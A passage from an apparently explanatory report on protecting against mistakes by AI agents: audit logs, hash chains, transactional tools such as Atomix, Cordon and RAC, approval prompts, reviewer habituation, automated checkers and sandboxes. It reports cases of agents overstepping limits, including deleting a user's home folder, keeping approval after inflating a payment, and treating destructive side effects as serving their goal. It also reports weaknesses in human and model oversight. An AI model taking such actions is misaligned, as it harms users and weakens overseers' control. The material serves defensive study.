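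All of these methods also had the unusual advantage of a complete list of the ways each simulated service could behave. A real payment service could fail in a way that nobody had listed. Fixed rules like those in the table are probably the better choice for a company with a few well-documented services, since they are simple to check and matched the planner.

### Tracing every action that used a bad fact

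Once someone has found a wrong value, the recorded sources can lead to everything that relied on it. In the original example, the search starts at record 2, where the agent wrote 4871. It finds the records that list record 2 as a source, then the records that list those, and continues until it finds no more. This reverses the dependency sets from the start of the example:

Affected(x) = {actions a : x is in Dep(a)}

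Affected(misreading) = {refund, closure, email}

If the order database itself had contained the wrong number, the search would start from that entry and could also find other runs that had read it. Such searches are fast even in a large collection. In NovaFabric, 99% of searches up to five links deep through 10 million recorded connections finished within 45.5 milliseconds.

An ordinary list of tool calls misses values that pass through a summary or the agent's long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a log that includes these transfers. In 120 runs with planted faults, the fault could be traced to the right step in 98.3% of cases with the full log, 48.3% when the links between pieces of content were removed, and 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the log to cover them, so faults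 in real use would probably be harder to trace.

A harness can record which text it gave the model, but not which part influenced the answer. If it logs the whole context as a source, nearly every later action appears to depend on every earlier one. It can instead prompt the model to list its sources, but the list may omit one.

### Detecting changes to the log

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log since the run. A hash is a short value computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before it. The short values here are invented:

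| Record | Content | How its hash is computed | Stored hash | Hash after an edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup returned customer 4817 | H(record 1) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Intent to refund $120 to customer 4871 | H(record 2, 7c1e) | 03ab | 5f60 |
| 3 | Refund succeeded | H(record 3, hash of record 2) | d952 | 81c4 |

If someone changes 4871 to 4817 in record 2 to hide the mistake, the record's stored hash will no longer match its content. They can recompute the hashes of records 2 and 3, but the chain will then end in 81c4 instead of d952. Anyone who kept the original final hash can tell that the log has changed.

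Without an outside copy, a change to the last record can go undetected. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log, the chain revealed every change except the one at the end. Adding a common hash for each batch of 100 records revealed all ten. To detect an operator who shows different logs to different people, they publish these batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. This would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost blockchain.

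None of this proves that the entries are true or complete. If the agent sends a second refund through a program that the harness does not log, the chain still matches. Anyone who holds the log's signing key can also sign a false record. In one of Arslan's tests, a model read a loan application for €40,000 as €4,000. Janus recorded the misread amount, and it paid out €4,000 when the approving model was replaced with a stand-in that accepted every application.

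Records can also be correct individually but wrong in combination. In an early version of Janus, a person could approve a payment of 100, and the agent could then change the amount to 1,000,000 and keep the approval. The audit found nothing wrong because it checked each decision separately. Arslan changed Janus to tie each approval to the exact proposal, then had to fix five other ways the same error could occur.

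*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses receipts built from hashes to connect the statements in an agent's final answer to the run that produced them. Each receipt covers the statement's position in the answer, the exact source passage, the version of the source and the events leading up to the answer. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute one of these parts. It caught more than 99% of the swaps that moved a receipt to a different statement, while a citation with a separate log caught 18%.

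A valid receipt shows that the agent cited a particular passage for a statement, but the passage may not support that statement. In a test, all 16 misleading statements passed both the receipt check and a simple word comparison. Writing a receipt took 0.19 milliseconds per run, checking it took 0.47, and rechecking the saved copy took 1.31.

### What it costs to keep and read a log

Shah and Kathrotia report that logging an action takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, citing Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured this on one computer with simulated agent actions. At that rate, logging a million calls a day would take 48 seconds and 512 MB of storage. Plain logging, without the hashes that protect against tampering, took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per action, so the hashes account for only part of the time and storage.

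The 48-microsecond median leaves out the slower work of closing each batch, which took about 4 milliseconds, or 30 with a signature for the blockchain. For a million calls, this would add roughly 40 seconds, or 5 minutes with signatures, though some of the work could run in the background.

Janus takes longer because it checks each action and waits for the disk. When it handled one step at a time, a step took a median of 5.39 milliseconds, which adds about 1.5 hours of waiting per million steps, spread over all the runs. With 64 steps at once, the median rose to between 22 and 28 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a model response that takes seconds. Janus also checks finished logs quickly, verifying 100 million records in 254.5 seconds.

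Long tool results and images take up far more space than short text records. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand logged transfers take about half a megabyte as text, but hundreds of megabytes or more with full screenshots.

The log may also contain passwords, addresses and payment details. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic facts in the main log and encrypt the full content separately. Each record has its own key, so an auditor can read the records under investigation and no others. The operator can also destroy the key from which a batch's record keys are derived, which makes the batch's content unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. If the encrypted content is lost, it cannot be recovered from the hashes.

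A plain hash is weak protection for a four-digit customer number, because anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and compare the results. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashes that also depend on a secret key. NovaFabric strips credentials from its records. In a test, its corrected rules removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Identifiers in a log can also leak information, and Stripe advises against using email addresses or other personal data in idempotency keys.

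The largest burden of logging may be the time people spend reading the logs. At ten seconds per record, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million records. Splitting each record into separate fields makes searching much faster. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check, a text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct record. But they knew what they were looking for, whereas an operator who does not yet suspect a mistake needs an alert or a complaint to know where to start. Automatic judges still often point to the wrong step.

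## Holding back and offsetting external effects

A log can show that the refund went to the wrong customer, but by then the shop has paid. The shop could keep the agent's actions provisional until they have been checked, or decide beforehand how to offset each one. Both ideas come from databases, where they work well because the database controls everything it may have to undo.

### Transactions and sagas

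Gray defined a transaction as atomic (all or nothing), durable (its effects survive failures) and consistent (it changes the state correctly). If the shop kept its payments, accounts and messages in one database, it could put the refund, the closure and the email into a single transaction. The database would keep the old values, hide the new ones from other users, and restore the old ones if any step failed.

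Databases often hide unfinished changes by locking the records, so other transactions have to wait. Waiting is harmless for a few milliseconds but not for an hour. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions offset the steps that did.

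| Step of the saga | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Refund $120 | Charge the customer $120 |
| Close the account record | Reopen it |
| Email a confirmation | Email an apology |

If the email fails for good, the system works backwards: it reopens the record and then makes the charge.

A saga is not atomic, because each step becomes visible as soon as it commits. Customer 4871 could spend the $120 before the compensation runs. Or suppose another program reads that the account is closed and cancels the customer's open orders. Reopening the account does not restore the orders, so the system has to undo the cancellations too, and then anything that relied on them. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls this a cascading abort.

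Agents break several assumptions behind these methods, including that the system can store unfinished changes privately or take them back. A live server cluster or an outside service usually allows neither, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper on *CoAgent*, a system for agents that work on the same data.

Agents also think for minutes at a time. Lyu and colleagues tested pairs of agents on ten workloads in which both needed the same data. With locks, the agents deadlocked (each waited for the other) 0.81 times per trial, and running them at the same time was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other. Databases can also let transactions run without locks and restart one if they conflict. With agents, this was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

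A saga needs a compensating action for every step. Programmers can write these in advance only if they know the steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The more important problem in the refund example is that a saga starts compensating when something fails. The refund to customer 4871 succeeds, so it would not trigger compensation.

### Sorting effects by how they can be undone

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that applies these ideas to tool calls. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that names the records a call touches and puts its effect into a class:

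| Class | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost (database write, refundable booking) | Atomix runs it at once | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable (local file write) | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible (email, money transfer) | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

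Suppose the shop classes the refund as reversible at a cost. The run with the swapped digits would then go like this:

1. The agent refunds $120 to customer 4871. Atomix records a new charge as the compensation.
2. The agent closes record 4871. Atomix records how to reopen it.
3. The agent requests the email, and Atomix holds it.
4. The harness seals the transaction, after which no further action can join it.
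5. A check that the shop has written compares the refund with the order, finds two different customer numbers and vetoes the commit.
6. Atomix discards the email, reopens the record and charges customer 4871 $120.

The customer never receives the email but may still refuse the charge. The shop could avoid this by classifying the refund as irreversible, so that Atomix holds it too. But the agent is supposed to close the account only after the refund has gone through, and a queued refund has not yet gone through. The shop would have to either let the agent close the account based on a provisional acknowledgement or leave the closure for a later transaction. Holding an action back is therefore easiest when no later step needs its result, as with the email.

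Before committing, Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same records. Each transaction T gets a number, e(T), that fixes its place in the order. Each record r has a frontier, which the harness raises to e only when every transaction on that record with a number below e has finished. T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or changed.

For example, if the refund is in transaction 12 and a stock agent is still correcting the same order in transaction 9, transaction 12 has to wait. When transaction 9 finishes, Atomix checks whether the order has changed since the refund agent read it. If it has, Atomix aborts transaction 12 and retries it with the new data.

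In a test, four agents tried to cancel and modify the same orders. About five conflicting changes got through per run without coordination, compared with none in 100 runs with Atomix. Locking the records for each agent's whole workflow was just as safe but made agents wait about 112 milliseconds on average, even though the simulated planning pauses were much shorter than a real agent's.

### How Atomix handles faults

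Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes after the tool had already acted. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or half-finished effects. They repeated the test with other models on website and desktop tasks:

| Method | Customer service, 10% faults | Customer service, 30% faults | Websites, 30% faults | Desktop, 30% faults |
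|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 57% | 37% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 53% | 37% |
| Locks, write-ahead log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 48% | 32% |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In customer service at the 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded cleanly in 17 of 30 runs. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's own state and runs it again, did so in 16. This is a tie, and the two were also statistically tied in a larger comparison with 114 runs each at the 10% rate. The other six methods, three of which are not in the table, succeeded cleanly in 0–7% of runs. The researchers tested their own simplified versions of all the rival methods, so a mature product might do better.

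The results also depend on whether faults come in bursts. With bursts of three and an overall fault rate of about 12%, Atomix had 20 clean successes out of 30 and unprotected agents had 18. Real outages often affect several calls in a row, so Atomix's advantage in practice may be closer to this gap than to the one in the table.

A separate test with a real mail and message receiver shows more clearly what holding effects back achieves. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which a task requested a message and then had to abort, for example because a tool failed or a check vetoed the commit:

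| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 | Code needed per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 17 lines |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | About 50 lines |
| Locks, write-ahead log and rollback | 0 | About 30 lines |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Not comparable |
| Atomix with the message wrongly classed | 300 | 17 lines |
| Saga compensation | 400 | About 30 lines |
| No protection | 500 | None |

With try-confirm-cancel, a tool first reserves an action and later confirms or cancels it. Every method delivered all 500 messages from tasks that were supposed to finish. Checkpoint replay, which had tied with Atomix on recovery, sent duplicate messages when it repeated calls after a failure or timeout. Saga compensation could not recall messages already sent.

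The zeros are unsurprising, since any method that holds a message until the end can discard it. Atomix's advantage over the other two methods that sent no unwanted messages is that it needs less code per tool. It adds a negligible delay of about 8 microseconds per step.

### Checking the whole task before commit

Atomix leaves the content of the final check to the developer. Cordon, the system from which the dependency sets in the refund example come, supplies rules for this check and applies them to everything the task has done. It works in three phases:

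1. **Prepare.** Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real workspace. It puts external actions into an outbox, where each entry lists the recipient, the content, and the earlier results it depends on. It also builds a graph of these dependencies as the run proceeds.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the graph, the pending actions and the agent's permissions together. For example, it looks for a path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, even if a summary in between no longer contains the secret word for word.
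3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the actions.

In the refund example, the refund and the email would both wait in the outbox. Cordon's general rules do not compare customer numbers, so they would stop the refund only if the shop had limited the agent's authority to customer 4817.

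Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a risky action such as writing to a sensitive file, sending out a secret or deleting many files at once. Unprotected agents carried out all 45. Adapters modelled on nine kinds of existing defence stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The researchers built the workflows and adapters themselves, and the risks closely match the violations that Cordon's rules describe, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They also seem to have tested the nine defences only one at a time, so a company that combined several might stop more than 14.

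One of the workflows resembles September's accident with the clean-up script. A clean-up command would delete far more files than the task requires, but a sandbox permits it because it stays inside the folder it may change. Cordon checks the full list of pending deletions and aborts because the list exceeds a set limit.

All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon blocks harmless work. On ordinary tasks selected from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% in both cases on the other).

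Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to discard a failed step's file changes in 15 trials, and the agent could continue correctly after every one. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds, left 73 differences in a typical trial and never allowed the agent to continue correctly. Git's reset and clean commands together took 21.74 milliseconds and succeeded 12 times, failing when a file's permissions had changed. Cordon's rollback is fast because it does most of the work before a step fails. The whole sequence of failed step, rollback and test took longer with Cordon (179 milliseconds) than with Git (100–111 milliseconds).

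### Why the tasks took less time

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon reduced the average task time by 24.6–27.9%, but this excludes the time spent waiting for approval. With the waits included, the averages were:

| Setting | Average task time | Change | Calls to the model, all 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | | 162 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
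| Cordon, some requests approved | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon cutting runs short, so the model spent no time on the later steps of a risky task. This may not be the whole explanation, because the model made the fewest calls when the researchers approved every request.

Cordon is unlikely to speed up tasks for a company whose agents mostly do harmless work. Harmless runs would continue to the end, and Cordon's own processing took up 22–23% of the measured time even without the waits.

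### Tools that prepare their own undo

To cover actions that destroy what an undo would need, such as deleting a database, Lyu and colleagues build every tool in CoAgent from three parts:

1. `prepare` saves whatever the undo will need, such as a copy of the database's structure and contents.
2. `exec` carries out the action.
3. `reverse` uses the saved information to restore the earlier state.

CoAgent has a separate agent write tools whose changes can be undone, so that a person doesn't have to write one for every kind of change. This agent can examine the system but not change it. Starting with no tools, it built 25 over 71 server-maintenance tasks. Twelve of them made changes, and all twelve had a working `reverse` to undo the change. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the 71 tasks, while agents with an ordinary command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly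 to the list of tools, which gave the agents ideas about what to check, so the higher score is weak evidence that the undo helped.

CoAgent deletes the saved information when the agent's session commits, so it can undo a mistake while the agents are running but not one that someone discovers a week later. Saving a large database before deleting it may also take a long time.

Some tools, such as those that send mail or make payments, cannot have a `reverse`. CoAgent refuses calls to these tools until every agent earlier in a fixed order has committed. This prevents one agent from sending an email based on data that another is still changing. But if the refund agent were working alone, it would have no other agents to wait for, so the money would go to customer 4871 immediately.

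### Rolling back from a log

Developers can add compensation to an existing agent without rewriting it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, do this with a program that intercepts tool calls and records them. When a call fails, RAC goes through these steps:

1. It repeats the call if the problem looks temporary.
2. If that does not help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
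3. If that fails too, it reads the log backwards and compensates for every completed action.
4. It adds an account of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

To reverse a booking, RAC needs the information that `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight` and requires the confirmation number from the original booking. A developer or the tool's description can supply this information. Otherwise RAC gets it from a language model, as it did in most of the tests.

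On simulated customer-service tasks, adding RAC raised the same agents' success rates from 82% to 97% for airlines, from 90% to 100% for retail and from 45% to 99% for telecoms. SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations in advance, scored within two percentage points of RAC in all three. Successes include cases in which an agent correctly declined to act.

On five harder planning tasks from another benchmark, the plain agent succeeded in every attempt, so there was nothing for RAC to improve. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and tried each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

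| Task | Plain agent | Agent instructed to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task depends most on compensation, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three attempts at this task, which Perera and colleagues attribute to the model inventing information. The plain agent now handled the permanent machine failure every time. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the methods. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so their version may differ from the original.

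RAC's rollback undoes every completed action, which can do more harm than the failure itself. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the right customer and closes her account, but then cannot deliver the email. If retries and alternatives also fail, RAC would take back the correct refund.

### Wrong labels and failed compensations

These systems depend on someone describing each tool correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors into Atomix's adapters and counted the consequences in 200 trials each:

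| Error in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| It lists more records than the call touches | No violations, but possibly more waiting |
| It lists too few records | 66 conflicting changes |
| It puts an irreversible action in the wrong class | 17 irreversible actions leaked out |
| It has no compensation | 35 irreversible actions leaked out, with an alert |

A developer who is unsure which records to list can list too many, since the only harm is lost time. But no class is equally safe for every effect, because classifying everything as irreversible would deprive the agent of results it needs for its next step. Adapters, like permission checks, work only if the agent cannot bypass them.

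RAC makes a riskier assumption, treating any tool for which it finds no compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every tool without an undo would interrupt harmless operations such as printing text to a screen. But RAC then also treats sending an email that can't be recalled as having no side effects.

A compensation is itself a tool call and can fail. RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. RAC undoes actions in reverse order, and the refund came before the account closure. If the shop's database failed to reopen the account, RAC would never attempt the $120 charge, and a person would have to finish the rollback.

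Atomix reports which effects it could not clean up, so the operator knows where to look. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30% of the time, 43 of 600 transactions left effects behind, and Atomix identified all of them. In a similar test with this reporting switched off, it described 36 incompletely reversed transactions as clean.

Even a successful commit can stop halfway. If Atomix is holding both the refund and the email, it has to release them one after the other, so the refund may go through and the mail server may then permanently reject the email. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no system of this kind can prevent such partial releases unless the outside services support a shared commit. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went through.

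### When a held action goes out of date

While an action waits, the facts behind it may change. If a colleague refunds an order by hand, the agent's refund for that order has to stop, but it can go ahead if someone has only added a note. A check that compares version numbers blocks the agent's refund in both cases, because any edit to the order raises its version.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the cost of such caution. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the database just before the agent's write took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. Each check handled 3,520 prepared decisions:

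| Check just before the write | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The checks for any change and for a new version prevented every unsafe write, but agents completed fewer operations safely with them than with no check. The check of conditions also prevented every unsafe write and had the highest rate of safe completion, 74.4%. That figure includes cases in which the check blocked the agent because somebody else had already done the work.

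The 80% figure follows from the design of the test. The version check blocks the agent's action after any edit to the record itself, even a harmless one, and ignores changes elsewhere. How much it would disrupt work in a real company therefore depends on how often people edit the records that agents use. Atomix also uses version numbers to check for outdated data, so a new note on the order would make it abort the refund transaction and start again, even though nothing relevant had changed.

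A check of conditions catches only the dangers on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested five that were not on the list, such as another job starting to use a file just before the agent deletes it, and the check missed all five. The version check stopped the three that changed the same record but missed the two that changed something elsewhere. The researchers prevented the file conflict by making both programs lock the file's record before proceeding, which raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

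The version number also has to come from the system's own records. When the check used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, made the same kind of copying error that sends the refund to customer 4871. It wrote the wrong version number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version.

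What an agent is told after a block also affects whether it retries the action. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. Telling them which condition had failed and what the current value was reduced this to 1.6%. The models were all small open models, and larger ones may need less help.

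If another agent changes a value that the refund agent has read, CoAgent notifies the refund agent, whose model judges whether its plan still holds and redoes only the affected steps. On the ten contested workloads, this was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns. But in 5 of 100 trials, the model received the notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Such a mistake is minor when the agent is editing a configuration file, which it can edit again, but serious when it is about to pay somebody.

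### Committing a wrong plan

All of these systems can carry out a bad decision. In the refund example, no tool fails and no data goes out of date, so without the shop's own check Atomix would commit the refund to customer 4871 and release the email. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 22 well-formed transactions whose content was wrong. Atomix committed all 22 on its own and none with a suitable check attached, but someone had to know what to check for.

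*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents a system that tries to automate part of this check for agents that analyse data. The system divides a task into short cycles in which the agent explores the data, runs some code, and then validates the result. Only a validated cycle can change the shared workspace and the agent's memory. The system discards a failed cycle and tries again.

The validation can object to a step that produced no error message. A small language model estimates how well the evidence supports a choice y made up of n tokens:

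confidence(y) = exp( (1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ) )

Here p(yᵢ) is the probability the small model assigns to each token given the task, the evidence and the preceding tokens. The system compares the choice in the agent's code with the alternatives found during exploration. If that choice is not clearly better supported, the agent has to try again. In the refund example, the order lookup would support 4817 much better than 4871, so the check might catch the swapped digits. It would probably miss them if the agent had already written 4871 in its summary of the evidence.

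On 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6 with Qwen3.5-397B, and Claude Code scored 64.0 with the same model. The system ran more than twice as many code steps per task (22.8 against 9.4) but used fewer tokens. With the stronger model GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to about 3 points (77.4 against 74.2), and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

To test how much discarding failed cycles helps, Sun and colleagues also let those cycles change the workspace and memory. The score on the environmental-science tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3, although scores on these tasks varied a great deal between runs. The drop fits the evidence that agents repeat and build on errors in their context. The agents worked with files, so the system could discard a failed attempt completely. A failed attempt at the refund would already have paid someone unless the system had held the payment back.

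## Human approval, combined protections and when they pay

When a system holds back a payment, a person or a program has to decide whether to release it. In many agent products, the user decides by answering an approval prompt. The agent pauses, the screen shows the proposed call, and the user allows or refuses it.

### What a person can judge from a prompt

For the refund, the approval prompt might read "Refund $120 to customer 4871?" The amount is right but the customer number is wrong, and the user can discover that only by opening the order. The prompt would be more useful if it showed the customer number from the order record beside the one in the request.

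Shell commands are harder to judge because the damage may depend on things the command's text does not show. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell treats an unescaped `~` as the name of that folder. A user could easily read that command and approve it. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

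Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows what each command changed and keeps the changes provisional until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as serving its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. YoloFS covers only files, so it would not help with the refund.

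People also look at only part of a permission prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. Most looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). These sensible habits would do little to stop the wrong refund, because the user expects a refund at that point.

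Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because they relied on agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

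### How attention wears down

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); the company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, so they do push back when they have something they can judge.

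Anthropic also directly tested how attentive people are to approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with files to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative.

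Code review outside the laboratory shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents and found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over that period. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agent's code was good enough, but the drop in comments is also consistent with reviewers paying less attention.

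*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make a system less safe if their attention runs out. Suppose a cautious filter refers 200 actions to a person, and 10 of them are dangerous. If the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, they stop 0.8 on average. A more selective filter refers only 32 actions, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Because the person sees fewer than 50 prompts, they catch 17% of those 8, or about 1.4 on average, even though two dangerous actions never reach them.

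Showing people fewer prompts does not guarantee that they will review each one more carefully, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group approved or rejected every action individually. Another first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11. The first group approved 40% of the out-of-task actions. The second group approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer of these actions overall.

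The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so the rules decided little in advance. It is unclear why its members then approved more, but they may have assumed that a request that passed their own rules was probably fine. Yan also added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Replacing prompts with limits

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take about 33 minutes, and the 32 left after an 84% reduction take about 5 minutes. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess because Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds per prompt (142 seconds on 18 prompts).

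Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without approval, which saves the user from approving each one. When a command tries to reach a new host, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. Anthropic keeps a prompt for commands that would delete the home folder or other critical locations. Deleting an important file inside the project no longer triggers a prompt, so the user loses a weak check on that kind of mistake, though a snapshot can replace it.

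A second way to reduce the number of approval prompts users must answer is to have another model answer them. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which a fast filter blocks anything doubtful and a slower second pass reconsiders what the filter blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

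In the test with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but it would probably do worse on the refund. To keep the agent's arguments and hostile text from influencing it, the original checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. It would therefore not see that the lookup returned 4817. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

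### How Anthropic combines limits across its products

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of the limits around three of its products. Willison (2026), who complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, praised it for its detail. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the right strength of isolation depends on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do:

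| Product | Typical user | Where code runs | What the user has to judge | What a mistake can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | General public | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | Files from that session |
| Claude Code | Developers | Sandbox on the user's computer | Commands that need more access | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Office workers | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Which folder and services to connect | The shared folder and connected services |

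Developers can often tell what a shell command does, but Anthropic does not expect office workers to, so Cowork has a fixed boundary and keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. The user or an administrator can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would have protected the law professor's syllabus from deletion, though an agent could still overwrite a file with the wrong text.

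Anthropic revised several of these designs after problems appeared:

- **Approval in Claude Code.** The first version asked before every write, command and network connection. Users stopped paying attention within weeks, so Anthropic added the sandbox and later auto mode.
- **Project settings.** Claude Code used to read some of a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the folder. It now waits for the answer.
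- **The agent in Cowork.** The whole agent first ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside, where it can help the user fix the problem, and left the execution of code inside.
- **Permitted addresses.** A list of permitted hosts turned out to be too coarse, because permitting a host permits every function it offers. Cowork now also checks that requests to Anthropic's own service carry that session's credential.

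Anthropic had written most of the parts that failed, while established components such as gVisor did not fail. Isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on event logs retrieved afterwards. An operator who adds a stronger sandbox may therefore need better logging as well.

### How many developers use a sandbox

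Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 (51%) had never done so. The 35 could give several reasons:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of a good option | 11 |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 |
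| The agent's built-in protection is enough | 7 |
| Looked too difficult | 4 |

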